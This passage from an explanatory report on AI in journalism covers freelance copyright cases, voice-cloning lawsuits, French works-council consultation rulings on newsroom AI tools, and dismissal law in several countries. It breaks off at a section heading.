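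A freelancer's contract may let the publisher use their name "in connection with the work". Clickout would find it hard to argue that such a clause covers articles that another person or an AI wrote after the freelancer had left. The larger obstacle for the freelancer is probably money, because a few days of false bylines may not justify the cost of suing in another country.

### Le Progrès and Tasini

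In the 1990s, publishers put journalists' articles on the internet and in electronic databases under contracts written for print. Journalists in France and the United States sued, and courts in both countries decided that permission to print an article did not automatically include permission to publish it electronically.

Le Progrès, a daily newspaper in Lyon, put its staff's articles online without asking them. It argued that a newspaper is a collective work and that the company could therefore use the articles as it liked. On 9 December 1999 the Lyon appeal court agreed that the newspaper was a collective work but held that this did not entitle the company to use the articles as it liked. The journalists had agreed to let the company use their articles but had not specified how, so its right ended once it had printed them. *Copyright Rights of Journalists and Publication on Internet* (Blocman,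 2000) explains that the court did not regard online publication as an extension of the printed paper, because the layout disappeared, more people could read the article and it remained available for longer. The judges also noted that the article no longer appeared in a publication whose outlook the journalist had shared when signing the contract.

The American case, New York Times v. Tasini, concerned six freelancers whose articles had appeared in The New York Times, Newsday and Sports Illustrated. The publishers had supplied the articles to databases such as Lexis-Nexis. American copyright law lets a publisher reprint a freelance article in a revision of the same issue even without a written transfer of rights. In 2001 the Supreme Court held by seven votes to two that the databases were not revisions, because users retrieved each article on its own. The Court distinguished the databases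 from microfilm, which preserved the whole newspaper.

The ruling helped the freelancers less than it first appeared to. The Times responded by removing thousands of their articles from databases, and writers in a related class action were not paid until 2018, when they received about $9 million. In 1995, before the ruling, the Times had begun asking freelancers to sign over all rights, and other publishers did the same. In France, the issue was settled mainly by parliament, which passed the 2009 law so that employers no longer needed separate permission to put articles online.

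### Whether wider contracts work for AI

Contracts that transfer all rights mostly protect publishers who use AI on new articles in the United States and Britain. A freelancer who transfers all rights "in all media now known or later devised" has almost certainly given the publisher the right to run the article through a rewriting tool or license it for AI training. If the publisher owns the copyright outright, a court has little reason to ask, as in Tasini, whether an AI version is a revision of the original issue.

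Wider contracts do not cover articles that freelancers wrote before signing them. In Ray v. Classic FM (1998), a British music expert had compiled a catalogue for a radio station without transferring the copyright in writing. When the station wanted to license its database to stations abroad, the court held that its implied permission covered only the uses both sides had in mind at the start. A freelancer who sold an article to a British magazine in 1992 could make the same argument against licensing it for AI training. An American freelancer could rely on Tasini, but might face the argument that training is fair use and needs no permission. Copyright also protects wording and not facts, so a rewrite that keeps only the facts may not infringe.

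In the United States, an author can generally end a copyright transfer after 35 years, so writers who signed in 1995 can start reclaiming rights in 2030. Publishers can avoid this if both sides sign an agreement that the article is a "work made for hire", which makes the publisher its legal author from the start. Whether a publisher can keep licensing an article as part of its archive may therefore depend on the wording of an old freelance contract.

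A transfer of copyright also doesn't include the writer's name. A publisher with all rights in a freelance article can order AI versions of it, but naming the freelancer as their author could still be false. In France, the freelancer could object if a rewrite distorted the article, whatever the contract says. For authors there who aren't covered by the special rules for journalists, a clause selling rights for uses that nobody could foresee at signing must be explicit and give them a share of the revenue.

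The strongest objection to the wide contract is that a freelancer may receive $500 for an article and nothing more when the publisher sells AI versions or licenses the archive. The union at The New York Times is asking for a share of licensing revenue for staff, but freelancers have no union with a legal right to bargain for them. A fairer freelance contract would set separate terms for AI. For example, the publisher could print the article but would need the writer's approval for AI versions that carry their name, and would pay the writer a percentage of any training licence. Publishers may refuse because tracking such terms for thousands of articles is expensive. The added expense would be smaller if AI companies paid for archives by the article, since publishers would then have to keep the records anyway.

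### Lehrman and Sage against Lovo

Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage are voice actors who found work on Fiverr, an online freelance marketplace. Lovo, a company that sells synthetic voices, paid Lehrman $1,200 and Sage $400 for recordings. An employee promised Lehrman that his were for "research purposes only", and Sage was told that hers were test scripts for internal use. The actors later heard what sounded like Lehrman narrating a podcast. They allege that Lovo was selling copies of their voices as "Kyle Snow" and "Sally Coleman".

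In July 2025 a federal judge in New York, J. Paul Oetken, let part of the actors' case against Lovo proceed. Tushnet (2025) analyses the ruling in *AI voice cloning opinion narrows claims to ROP*. The contract claim survived because the actors could point to specific promises about how Lovo would use the recordings. Fiverr's standard terms also helped their case, because they required buyers to pay more for commercial or broadcast rights and Lovo had not. Few freelance writing contracts separate uses so clearly.

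The actors could also pursue their claims under New York's publicity law. Oetken held that the law can cover a digital copy of a living person's voice, and that Lovo couldn't avoid it by giving the voices invented names. He added that Lovo's customers could be liable too, so a newsroom that buys a synthetic narrator should find out whose voice it is.

Copyright helped the actors much less. It protects a recording against copying but does not stop someone from imitating the voice, so the claim over the synthetic speech failed. Sage could still sue over Lovo's use of her original recording in a pitch to investors. Oetken dismissed the claim over AI training because the complaint did not explain how training works, but he allowed the actors to amend the complaint.

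New York's publicity law covers only uses for advertising or trade, and Tushnet doubts that selling the voice itself is such a use. The law also exempts newsworthy uses. A publisher that cloned a presenter's voice to read the news might therefore have a better defence than Lovo, which used the voices to promote its software.

The case has since stalled. Lovo filed for liquidation on 27 May 2026, according to its *Notice of Bankruptcy* (2026). Oetken stayed the lawsuit the next day, which postponed a hearing on Lovo's latest attempt to have it dismissed (Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Berkeley-based AI company Lovo files for bankruptcy* (2026)). Lovo listed assets of $245,224 and debts of $17,788, according to Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors’ Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm’s Bankruptcy* (2026). The debt figure probably excludes anything Lovo might owe the actors. The bankruptcy court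 nevertheless lists the bankruptcy as a "no-asset" case, the Miami Herald reports, which means creditors should expect little or nothing. The 2025 ruling decided only that some of the claims were plausible, and the actors may never get to prove them.

### David Greene against Google

David Greene used to co-host NPR's news programme Morning Edition. In *Greene v. Google* (2026), he accuses Google of using his voice without permission for NotebookLM, a tool that can turn a user's documents into a podcast with two AI hosts. He says listeners mistook the default male host for him. Google denies the accusation and says it hired a professional actor for the voice, according to Creative Collaboration's *Google responds to claim that it stole David Greene’s voice* (2026).

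Greene sued Google in a California state court on 23 January 2026, relying on the right of publicity, unfair competition and unjust enrichment. Google moved the case to federal court in March, arguing that it was about copying recordings and so fell under copyright law, which overrides many state claims. Judge Charles Breyer disagreed on 23 July and returned the case to the state court (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion to Remand* (2026)). He reasoned that Greene was objecting to how the tool sounds, regardless of what Google used to train it, and that a voice cannot be copyrighted.

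Breyer relied on Midler v. Ford (1988), in which Bette Midler sued over an advertisement where another singer imitated her. He saw no reason to treat imitation by AI differently. The ruling matters to broadcasters because their employers often own the copyright in their recordings. If voice claims fell under copyright law, a presenter might have no claim against a synthetic copy.

Breyer did not decide whether Google copied Greene's voice. The state court still has to consider that, and Google's argument that he has no valid claim even under state law. If Google did hire an actor, Greene will probably have to show, as Midler did, that his voice is distinctive and widely known and that the company deliberately imitated it. A local radio reporter would struggle to meet that test, but would have a stronger case if an employer had made the copy from the reporter's own recordings.

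### Contract terms on digital replicas

A contract can forbid an employer to copy a reporter's voice, which avoids any argument over fame or imitation. In talks with McClatchy, unions in Washington state and Idaho found that the company wanted to keep the right to create AI impersonations of reporters for photos, podcasts and videos. They reached a tentative agreement that ruled this out, TheWrap reported. Managers at The New York Times offered not to create replicas of reporters' voices or likenesses without consent. Publishers can probably concede this more easily than limits on rewriting, since most have little use for a synthetic reporter and making one would be legally risky.

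Presenters can also agree to have their voices copied. NBC used an AI version of the sportscaster Al Michaels's voice, with his permission, for daily recaps of the 2024 Olympics. Someone as well known as Michaels can refuse or ask for a good fee, but a junior presenter's standard employment contract may include the same permission for no extra pay.

Since 2025, California and New York have limited contract clauses that let a digital replica do work a person would otherwise have done. In California, such a clause is unenforceable if it does not describe the intended uses reasonably specifically and the person had neither a lawyer nor a union in the negotiations. New York has a similar rule. An employer can comply by naming the use, such as reading overnight weather bulletins, and a presenter who needs the job may agree to it.

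## Works council consultation before a tool is introduced

A French works council can challenge an AI tool under its legal right to be consulted, without first negotiating a clause on AI. French judges have suspended AI tools at media companies that skipped the consultation. The council can't veto a tool, so its influence depends on the information and concessions it can get while the employer has to wait.

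### How the consultation works

Article L.2312-8 of the labour code requires consultation on "the introduction of new technologies" and on any important change to health, safety or working conditions. A council that relies on the second ground must show that the change is important, which can decide the case.

Management has to consult the works council before it makes the decision. The Tribunal judiciaire de Paris' *Ordonnance de référé rendue le 02 septembre 2025* (2025) summarises earlier case law, under which management has made a decision when it commits the company to something definite enough to affect how the company runs, even if the details are still open. A newspaper that resolves in March to have software write its sports results, and plans to pick a supplier in June, should therefore consult before March. If a project involves several successive decisions, the council has a right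 to be heard before each of them.

The employer first gives the council precise written information. The council can then appoint an accredited expert to study the tool and its likely effects. The employer pays 80% of the expert's fee for a study of new technology and the council pays 20%, according to DREETS PACA, the French labour administration's office in Provence. The expert's report is due at least 15 days before the council's deadline (CMS's *Le droit à expertise du comité social et économique*).

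The council normally has one month to give its opinion, or two if it uses an expert. The limit is three months if experts are involved and the company is consulting both a central council and local ones. Under the decree reproduced by French Business Law, a council that gives no opinion in time counts as having given a negative one, so it can't block a tool by staying silent. If it thinks the employer is withholding information, it can ask a judge to order disclosure, but the deadline stays the same unless the judge extends it.

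Management has to give reasons for how it responds to the opinion, but it can then introduce the tool unchanged.

An employer that introduces a tool before consultation is complete risks an interim order. If the judge finds a "manifestly unlawful disturbance", meaning an obvious breach of the law, they can order the consultation, suspend the tool until the consultation ends and set a penalty for each day of delay. Obstructing a works council is also a criminal offence, with a fine of €7,500, according to a guide by the union federation Solidaires. For a large publisher, losing the use of a tool is likely to matter more than the fine.

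These rules also implement EU Directive 2002/14, which gives employees in larger companies a right to information and consultation on decisions likely to substantially change how work is organised. The directive doesn't mention AI, but French judges use it in AI cases. The Paris judge relied on article 4 for the principle that the works council's opinion must come early enough to influence the decision, and on article 8, which requires adequate remedies, to justify suspending a tool.

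### The Infopro order of July 2025

Infopro Digital, which publishes trade titles such as L'Usine Nouvelle and La Gazette des communes, gave staff generative AI tools without consulting the works councils at two of its companies, Gisi and Groupe Moniteur. The tools could improve the style of articles, transcribe recordings, summarise text and draft articles from the transcripts, according to *L'IA suspendue*, a commentary by the law firm CMS.

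The councils spent months asking to be consulted. Their members say in SNJ's *Le tribunal dit stop au déploiement de l'Intelligence artificielle générative* that management refused because it did not regard generative AI as a new technology and did not expect it to affect jobs or the organisation of work. On 15 July 2025 a judge in Créteil, near Paris, rejected both arguments, holding that AI was beyond serious dispute a new technology and that its use in the press was likely to affect working conditions. According to CMS, this was the first time a French judge had expressly treated an AI tool as new technology under article L.2312-8.

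The judge suspended the tools until the consultations were over, with a penalty of €1,000 a day, and awarded each council €5,000 in damages and €2,000 in costs. The councils had also asked the judge to suspend Infopro's working groups on AI, which had been meeting for more than a year, but the judge let them continue. The distinction is sensible because a group that discusses a tool doesn't change anyone's work, and management needs some preparation before it has a plan to present. But such a group can settle most of the important questions before the councils are consulted.

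According to the staff representatives' account in SNJ-CGT's *Déploiement des outils d'intelligence artificielle générative (IAg) à Infopro Digital*, management then switched off only two tools, ChatGPT and an assistant called Digi, at the end of August. The consultations opened in late September. Both councils hired the same expert firm, which studied the plan for two months and concluded that it was largely incomplete and that staff were untrained and poorly informed. Both councils gave unfavourable opinions.

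By 9 December, management had announced that the two tools would be available again. It had rejected a charter on AI and regular consultations as the project developed, and had promised only a training plan, which the councils' members thought might be far too small. This is one side's account, but it is consistent with the law, which required Infopro to consult the councils but not to get their agreement.

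In May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal ruled for a works council in a very similar case. Flichy Grangé's *Consultation with the Workers' Council before introducing AI technologies into the company* (2026), a law firm's summary, identifies the employer only as a specialist media company, so this may be the Infopro dispute on appeal. The company had an editorial assistant on its intranet and an IT policy regulating tools such as ChatGPT. The court held that a technology is new if it is new to the company, even if it is common elsewhere and some employees had already been using AI on their own initiative.

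### Why one France Télévisions tool was new and the other wasn't

France Télévisions, the French public broadcaster, also refused to consult its central works council about two AI tools, MedIAGen and Raiponse. In an order of 2 September 2025, Judge Sandra Mitterrand found that it should have consulted the council about MedIAGen, but not about version 2 of Raiponse.

Until 2018, the labour code required consultation only on important projects to introduce technology, and only if the technology was likely to affect jobs, skills, pay, training or working conditions. Article L.2312-8 no longer contains those conditions. From this she concluded that a new technology doesn't have to be important to require consultation and only has to be likely to affect workers in some way. She also wrote that any technology using AI is plainly new. That reasoning alone would have made consultation mandatory for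 both tools, but she also considered what each tool changed for the staff.

Raiponse is a chatbot that has answered employees' questions about leave and other matters since November 2022. The council gave its opinion on the first version in June 2022. Version 2, launched in March 2025, replaced the older language software with a large language model. France Télévisions said the new version gave fuller answers on more subjects. The council feared that wrong answers might lead employees to give up rights they had. Judge Mitterrand replied that this risk was not new, because the first version had answered only about 85% of questions correctly. The council had also raised the possible effect on human resources jobs about the first version. The judge considered that the council had not shown, or even precisely alleged, that version 2 had any new function likely to affect workers.

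That reasoning is open to question. According to France Télévisions' own documents, version 2 could summarise text, draft content and translate, and a chatbot that writes its own answers can probably make more convincing errors than its predecessor. But the council did not identify in its case whose work these functions would change. A newsroom council could identify the affected workers more easily if its employer replaced a template system for company results with a generative tool that drafts any kind of story, because the council could name the reporters who write those stories.

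MedIAGen is a secure platform through which staff can use commercial generative AI tools. About 800 people had used it since the second quarter of 2024, and France Télévisions wanted to offer it to everyone. The company argued that employees were already visiting public AI sites from their work computers, that the platform only made this safer, and that nobody had to use it.

Judge Mitterrand found that MedIAGen did more than that, relying mainly on the company's own presentations, which described aims such as faster content creation and greater operational efficiency. Users could build assistants to automate everyday tasks, such as summarising or rewriting documents. She thought the training course that staff had to take before using the platform would spread its use and increase its effects. The company had never consulted the council about the platform, even when the first 800 people got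 access.

The judge gave France Télévisions 15 days to open a consultation and suspended the deployment until it was complete. The company faced a penalty of €1,500 a day for failing to start the consultation and another for failing to suspend the platform. Each could run for up to six months, or about €270,000. The judge refused the council's claim for €10,000 in damages because the company had informed the council about MedIAGen and had an arguable reason for thinking it didn't have to do more.

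Under the two findings, a technology counts as new if the company has never consulted its works council about it and it is likely to affect people's work. If the council has already given an opinion on a tool, an upgrade counts as new only if it has a further effect on people's work. Whether the software contains AI matters less than the judge's general remarks suggest.

### Replacement software and trial periods

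A judge in Nanterre, west of Paris, interpreted the notion even more broadly in January 2026. CS Group, a French IT company, wanted to replace software in which employees recorded their skills and generated CVs. In the Tribunal judiciaire de Nanterre's *Ordonnance de référé rendue le 29 janvier 2026* (2026), the judge accepted that the old software already used AI and that the new programs could not do substantially more. She still ordered a consultation and suspended the new programs, backing each order with a penalty of €500 a day for up to 90 days.

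Only two business units at CS Group had used the old software, while the new programs were for everyone. Managers would also use the data in annual appraisals for the first time. CMS's *Déploiement de l'IA* concludes that a tool's effects mattered more to this judge than its technical novelty. A publisher that has used software for years to count page views could face the same result if it started using the figures to appraise reporters.

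An earlier Nanterre order, of 14 February 2025, dealt with trials of AI tools. Semaine sociale Lamy (2025), a French law journal, describes the question as whether the council should be consulted on the trial itself or at its end, when the employer can use the results to choose a system. The company told its council about several AI applications in January 2024 but opened a consultation only in September, after the council had gone to court. The council then complained that staff were already using the applications, and the company replied that it was only testing them.

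The judge called the supposed test "a first implementation" and suspended the applications, some of which had been in use for several months, according to CMS's *Quand le CSE stoppe le déploiement de l'IA*. An employer therefore can't avoid consultation by calling a rollout a pilot.

On 10 February 2026, a Paris judge ruled that an employer had no duty to consult its works council about a genuine pilot. The employer had offered staff Microsoft's assistant Copilot 365 for four months, and only volunteers used it. The judge cancelled the council's appointment of an expert. CMS's *Copilot 365 n'est pas un projet important* reports two reasons. The employer had not yet decided whether to adopt the assistant, and the council had relied on fears that jobs might disappear or work might intensify, without identifying any specific tasks or posts that the assistant would affect. The judge added that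 higher productivity is not in itself a risk to health.

This order conflicts less with the others than its result suggests. The council had chosen the harder ground, arguing that Copilot was an important change to working conditions and not that it was a new technology. CMS believes the council would also have lost on the other ground, because the judge found no definite effect on anyone's work. That is plausible for a four-month trial but less certain for a permanent rollout in a newsroom, where journalists would soon be using a general assistant to summarise reports and draft copy.

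Trials can also begin without a management decision. In May 2026, a committee on new technology at France Télévisions heard that technicians were testing AI to clean up sound, transcribe footage and search it by keyword. Management said that enthusiastic technicians often start these tests themselves (Commission Nouvelles technologies et Transformation (2026)). It did not give the committee a full account of the tests because it was keeping that for a consultation of the central works council at the end of the month. If a tool spreads from one colleague to the next during testing, it may be in general use before anyone has formally decided to introduce it.

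### What judges agree on and where they differ

The press cases support a fairly clear rule that a publisher must consult its works council before giving journalists a tool that is new to the company and likely to affect their work. This applies even if other publishers or some of its own staff already use the tool.

Judges differ on how much evidence of an effect the council needs. In Créteil, the judge inferred an effect from what the tools did and from the sector. Judge Mitterrand accepted potential effects, although she acknowledged that nobody yet knew exactly what they would be. The judge in the Copilot case dismissed similar fears as hypothetical.

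Grégoire Loiseau, a law professor who works with CMS, criticises the MedIAGen decision in CMS's *Intelligence artificielle*. He argues that a council should not have to prove harm but must identify a foreseeable risk. If it demands a consultation without first identifying such a risk, he argues, it can't use the expert's later report to justify that demand. Hundreds of people had been using MedIAGen for about a year by the time the council went to court, so the council could have asked them how their work had changed.

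Loiseau is right that article L.2312-8 can't cover every piece of software. But a strict test would favour employers that say little about their plans, since the council usually needs the consultation to find out what the tool will do. The MedIAGen decision already gives employers a reason to describe their tools as blandly as possible, because the company lost largely because of what it said in its own presentations. The best compromise is probably to ask the council to name the tasks a tool can take over or change. A council could do that from a product description, without an expert.

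The Paris and Nanterre orders also differ on upgrades and replacements. The Paris judge treated Raiponse's move to a large language model as a continuation of the existing tool, while the Nanterre judge treated equivalent software as new because more people would use it and for more purposes. The orders don't flatly contradict each other, since both judges looked for a change in workers' situation and all staff could already use the first version of Raiponse. But the Nanterre approach is easier for a council to use. Solidaires goes much further and advises councils to examine every update on the assumption that it will almost always affect working conditions, which the Raiponse decision doesn't support.

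### When a plan is definite enough

A judge may rule that there is nothing to consult about yet if a works council acts too early, but management may have already decided everything important by the time the plan is finished.

In May 2026, management at the French news agency Agence France-Presse (AFP) was about to present to the works council a report of about 50 pages on AI in journalism, which the agency had commissioned from the consultancy Sopra Steria. The report describes an "event capsule", a package of information for which journalists would collect and verify data. AFP's chief executive, Fabrice Fries, told the unions that the report was not the agency's AI plan and that the agency had not yet made any decisions. But the journalists' union SNJ-CGT (2026) thought the report left little room for doubt. It quoted Fries as telling a conference that there would be less and less need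 for people who write, and complained that the report did not mention job cuts.

A consultant's report isn't a decision, so the council would probably have struggled to obtain a court order at that stage. It would have a stronger case if AFP started building the capsule and consulted only on how journalists should fill it, because the council is entitled to be heard on whether to introduce the capsule at all, and AFP would already have decided that.

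A French works council that appoints an expert before the employer's plans are definite risks having the appointment cancelled. Konbini, a digital media company, planned to dismiss nine employees, including eight journalists, a quarter of its total. AI played no part in the case. The works council appointed an expert to study the effects on the remaining staff. The Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, upheld the cancellation of that appointment in *Arrêt du 8 juillet 2026* (2026), because Konbini had not yet planned any new organisation for the newsroom and the project was only an outline. The evidence that the remaining journalists would be overloaded dated from after the council's vote.

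An employer's lawsuit contesting the need for an expert normally suspends the consultation period. In the Konbini case, the court held that this doesn't apply to a consultation on fewer than ten redundancies, for which the law provides no expert. The council's one-month consultation period had therefore expired on 22 November 2024, while the two sides were still in court. A council that expects AI to lead to small rounds of job cuts would do better to request an expert when the employer introduces the tool.

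### The German exemption for media companies

German works councils have stronger rights over technology than French ones, though their rights are weaker in media companies. Under section 87 of the Works Constitution Act, an employer needs the council's agreement to introduce a technical system that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. If they can't agree, a conciliation board makes a binding decision. Many AI tools record who used them and when, so this right covers many tools that employers didn't buy to monitor staff. Since 2021 the act has also expressly required employers to inform and consult the council about planned uses of AI, and it presumes that the council needs an expert to assess them.

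Works councils' consultation rights have limits. In January 2024 the Hamburg labour court refused to stop a company outside the media from letting employees use ChatGPT through their own accounts. The employer couldn't see what employees did in those accounts, so it had no means of monitoring them.

Section 118 of Germany's Works Constitution Act limits how the act applies to companies whose main purpose is reporting or expressing opinions. A works council's rights don't apply where they would conflict with that purpose. The aim is to keep the council, which also represents sales and technical staff, from influencing what a newspaper prints. Media companies also don't have to set up an economic committee, which in other companies informs employee representatives about finances and plans to rationalise work.

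In 2002, the Federal Labour Court applied the exemption to a business newspaper that had restricted its editors' share ownership and outside work, and required them to declare their shares on a standard form. The court held that the works council had a say in the form but not in the restrictions, because the restrictions protected the independence of the reporting. The distinction resembles the one in the American Pottstown Mercury case, where a publisher could claim an exception only for narrow rules that protected its editorial integrity.

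By analogy, a German publisher could decide without the council's agreement which kinds of story AI may write. The publisher would find it harder to exclude the council from deciding whether managers may see how often each sub-editor uses the tool, because this has little to do with the newspaper's content. The council would also probably keep its rights to information and consultation in most cases, since they leave the final decision with the publisher.

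The exemption matters more when jobs are at stake. In June 2023 Axel Springer's tabloid Bild announced cuts and told staff that AI or automated processes would take over some of their colleagues' tasks. In an ordinary company of that size, the works council could have insisted on negotiating whether and how to carry out such a plan. In a media company it can insist only on a social plan, which compensates employees for their losses.

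EU law allows this difference. Directive 2002/14 lets member states keep special rules for companies that provide information or express opinions, if those rules existed when the directive took effect. The French cases suggest that publishers may not need so much protection from consultation. Infopro and France Télévisions had to consult their councils about AI, but neither lost control over what it published.

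### What workers gain from delay and information

At Infopro, the court order kept two tools switched off for about three months. If management had consulted properly from the start, with an expert, the procedure would have taken at most two months. An employer that follows the law therefore faces only a short delay, and that delay won't save a job that software can do.

The delay can even make work less safe. France Télévisions built MedIAGen partly because employees were already using public AI sites, and some may have gone back to those sites during the suspension. A judge could reduce this risk by suspending only the expansion of a tool and letting existing users keep their access. Loiseau adds that a suspension makes sense only if the employer can still change its plans in response to the council's opinion. Employers can usually change their plans for software, because switching off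 or reconfiguring a tool is much easier than reversing an office move.

Consultation also doesn't ensure that management gives useful answers. The works council for France 3, France Télévisions' regional network, gave its opinion in January 2026 on software that automates work in the studio control rooms. The council doesn't describe the software as AI, but the duty to consult covers any new technology. In May, all 24 voting members found that management had replied mostly with statements of principle, with no timetable for involving them and no guarantee of extra staff (CSE du Réseau France 3, *Résolution des élus CSE réseau France 3*, 2026). They asked for a plan to prevent stress and for regular emergency drills, since smaller crews would have to handle any problems during a live broadcast. They also pointed out that no vision operator had taken part in the risk assessment at Poitiers,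 a pilot site.

Specific requests like these are probably the most useful result of a consultation. An employer that won't give up a tool may still agree to train people, keep a second person in the control room or leave usage data out of appraisals. Management can also refuse these requests, and the council then has little legal leverage unless the plan endangers employees' health.

The American union at Politico had a contract that didn't stop the company from using the two disputed tools during the case, but Politico eventually gave them up for good. The French councils got Infopro's tools suspended within weeks of the order without any contract, but the tools then returned. French law gives workers more power before a tool is introduced than a strong contract does, but less over what happens afterwards. A French union can try to combine the two by negotiating a collective agreement on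 AI while the tool is suspended and the employer is keen to get it back.

Consultation creates written records that may still be useful after the delay ends. A company has to tell the council in writing what it expects a tool to do, and the minutes record what managers say in the meetings. In the CS Group case, the judge relied on the minutes of a single council meeting to establish that the new software would affect everyone. Employees could also use such records if a company later dismisses them and gives AI as the reason. Infopro's management had told its councils that generative AI was unlikely to affect jobs. The company later cited AI when cutting sub-editors' posts, which led to a separate court order in 2026.

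## Dismissal law when AI is the stated reason

In Britain, an employer has a lawful reason to dismiss a sub-editor if software can now do the job. In France it may have one, and in most of the United States it doesn't need one. Some American union contracts forbid such layoffs. Workers without that protection depend on general dismissal law, which mostly regulates how employers carry out the cuts. The main case involving journalists concerns Infopro Digital, a French trade publisher. A court ordered it in July 2025 to consult its works councils about AI, and in May 2026 the company announced that it would abolish all its sub-editors' posts.

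### Technological change as a ground for dismissal in France

French law lets an employer dismiss people for economic reasons if it abolishes or transforms their jobs. The labour code lists four such reasons: economic difficulties, technological change, a reorganisation needed to keep the company competitive, and closure of the business. The Cour de cassation has treated technological change as a ground of its own since at least 2002, so a company that relies on it doesn't have to show that it is losing money or falling behind its rivals.

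The employer has to show that the technology is the reason for cutting the job. French courts can treat a sub-editor's post as abolished even if the employer shares out the work among the remaining staff, but not if the employer hires somebody else to do essentially the same job under a new title.

In French law, "technological change" as a ground for dismissal is narrower than the "new technology" that an employer must discuss with its works council. An employer must consult the council when a tool is new to the company and likely to affect people's work, but the tool justifies a dismissal only if it has made a job unnecessary or very different. An AI grammar checker, for example, could require a consultation without justifying any dismissals.

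Even with a valid reason, the employer may dismiss an employee only after making every effort to train them and looking for a suitable vacancy in the company and the rest of its group in France. Suppose a publisher replaces ten sub-editor posts with three posts for editors who supervise an AI tool. If one of the new posts is vacant and a sub-editor could learn the job in a few weeks, a publisher that dismisses her without offering it to her will probably lose in court.

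Before the French labour administration approves a redundancy plan, it examines the consultation and the support measures, but not the economic reason for the cuts. Only the court that hears a dismissal claim can rule on that reason, as the Tribunal administratif de Cergy-Pontoise (2025), an administrative court near Paris, noted in a dispute unrelated to AI. Whether AI justified a dismissal is therefore decided after the employee has left.

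A publisher can also replace people with AI but give a different legal ground for the dismissals. Staff at the magazine Le Point demonstrated in June 2025 against a plan to cut 58 posts. *Plan social au journal Le Point* (Levy, 2025), a photographer's caption, reports that proofreading was hit hardest, in favour of AI, but doesn't give the legal ground. If an employer relies on competitiveness, AI is only its way of saving money, and the dispute is about whether the company's position required the saving.

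### Redundancy in Britain

In Britain an employee is redundant if the business needs fewer employees to do work of a particular kind, even if the amount of work has not fallen. A newspaper with as many articles to correct as ever may still make sub-editors redundant because software corrects them. In Murray v Foyle Meats (1999), the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, said a tribunal should simply ask whether the need for employees had fallen and whether that had caused the dismissal.

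British tribunals rarely question the business decision behind a redundancy. A sub-editor could argue that her newspaper used AI as a pretext for getting rid of her. But if the newspaper honestly intended to rely on the tool instead of her, she would not win by arguing that it did the job worse.

The employer must also act fairly. In Polkey v A E Dayton Services (1987), a company had dismissed a van driver without warning. The House of Lords held that an employer should normally warn and consult the people at risk, choose fairly among them and consider them for other jobs. If it does none of this, the dismissal is usually unfair even when the redundancy is genuine. But the tribunal can reduce the compensation if the employee would probably have lost the job anyway. Most employees need two years' service to claim, a period that falls to six months in January 2027.

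An employer that proposes 20 or more redundancies at one establishment within 90 days must also consult the union or elected representatives. Consultation must start at least 30 days before the first dismissal, or 45 days before if the employer proposes 100 or more. GB News's proposal to cut up to 90 jobs falls under the 30-day rule. Infopro's 19 job cuts would have been too few to require collective consultation in Britain. If an employer fails to consult, a tribunal can award each affected employee up to 180 days' pay, twice the maximum before April 2026.

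### At-will employment in the United States

An American publisher can dismiss its copy editors because a chatbot is taking over their work, or without giving a reason. Montana is the only state that generally requires good cause for dismissal after a probation period.

Federal law requires 60 days' notice of layoffs only from employers with at least 100 employees, and usually only when 50 or more people lose their jobs at a single site. McClatchy spread its September 2026 layoffs over 17 publications, so most or all of those newsrooms were probably below the federal threshold. Some states set lower thresholds. Since 2025, New York's layoff notice form has included a question about whether automation contributed to the cuts, but answering yes doesn't make the layoffs unlawful.

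Discrimination law still applies to the choice of whom to dismiss. If a publisher closes its copy desk and most of the copy editors are over 50, they could sue for age discrimination. The publisher has a defence if it relied on a reasonable factor other than age, and the fact that software now does the work would probably qualify. The defence would be weaker if the publisher had kept younger copy editors whose work the same tool could do. The dismissed editors may be able to find that out, because an employer that offers a group of workers over 40 severance in return for waiving age claims must list the job titles and ages of those it selected and those it kept.

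### Chinese rulings against replacement by AI

China has gone furthest in rejecting AI as a reason for dismissal, though the cases were not about the media. franceinfo's *En Chine, une entreprise vient d'être condamnée pour avoir remplacé un employé* (2026) describes a Hangzhou court's ruling that a company could not dismiss a man because another AI had taken over his job of checking the quality of AI-generated answers to customers. A labour arbitration panel in Beijing had already ruled for a worker whose employer had automated the collection of map data. Chinese law allows dismissal when a major change in objective circumstances makes a contract impossible to perform, and the panel held that a company's own decision to adopt AI is not such a change. French and British employers don't face this obstacle, since both countries' laws let employers choose their technology. The Chinese rulings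 don't bind other courts in China.

### Infopro's plan to abolish 19 posts

On 4 May 2026, Infopro's management told the works councils at its subsidiaries Groupe Moniteur and Gisi that it would abolish the posts of all 19 sub-editors on permanent contracts. In return, it would create five *chef d'édition* posts, for editors who would have to work with AI across 26 titles. These details come from the staff representatives' statement, SNJ-CGT's *Infopro Digital : comment licencier économiquement avec 27% de marge ?* (2026). According to Bouvines's union-side account, *A Infopro, l'IA serait génératrice de chômage* (2026), staff went on strike on 6 and 7 May and passed a vote of no confidence in management.

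Management justified its plan by citing technological change and falling print runs, although it had spent months denying that generative AI was a new technology. Jérôme Ribault, a union delegate, told Bouvines that when staff representatives asked to be consulted, management replied that the tool was only an improved version of Word. On 21 May, 17 days after management announced the plan, the Paris Court of Appeal rejected the company's claim that generative AI was not a new technology.

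The contradiction is embarrassing but probably does not invalidate the plan, because a tool can be minor when an employer introduces it and important two years later. Management's failure to prepare the sub-editors is harder to explain if it expected AI to change their job this much. The staff representatives say management had classed sub-editing as an occupation "at risk" and announced retraining, but never provided it. That could matter in a labour court, because French employers have a continuing duty to keep their staff employable as technology changes.

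Management proposed other jobs for 12 of the 19. Five would get the new editing posts, and seven could become writers, picture editors, a video journalist or the head of a layout team. The remaining seven of the 19 received no offer.

### How Infopro tested the tool

Management told the works councils that its tests had been "very conclusive". According to Ribault, a small team with no journalists had run the tool on a few dozen articles. Staff representatives saw a demonstration only after the company had announced the plan and opened the redundancy procedure.

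Ribault attended that demonstration. The tool took a raw article, corrected the typography and spelling, proposed a rewrite and checked the facts. But the fact check only highlighted facts, including old ones, and the rewrite was longer than the original.

One demonstration described by an opponent of the plan is weak evidence. Infopro could easily fix the length of the rewrites by telling the generative tool to write less. The fact check is a more serious problem, because highlighting a figure only shows a sub-editor where to look. Somebody still has to find out whether the figure is right.

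A test on separate articles also leaves out much of a magazine sub-editor's work, such as fitting articles to their pages, matching headlines and captions to the text, and handling changes shortly before printing. The staff representatives complained that management could not show them one complete magazine that the tool had checked without human help. Infopro planned to produce a trial issue in June.

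### The labour administration's letters of July

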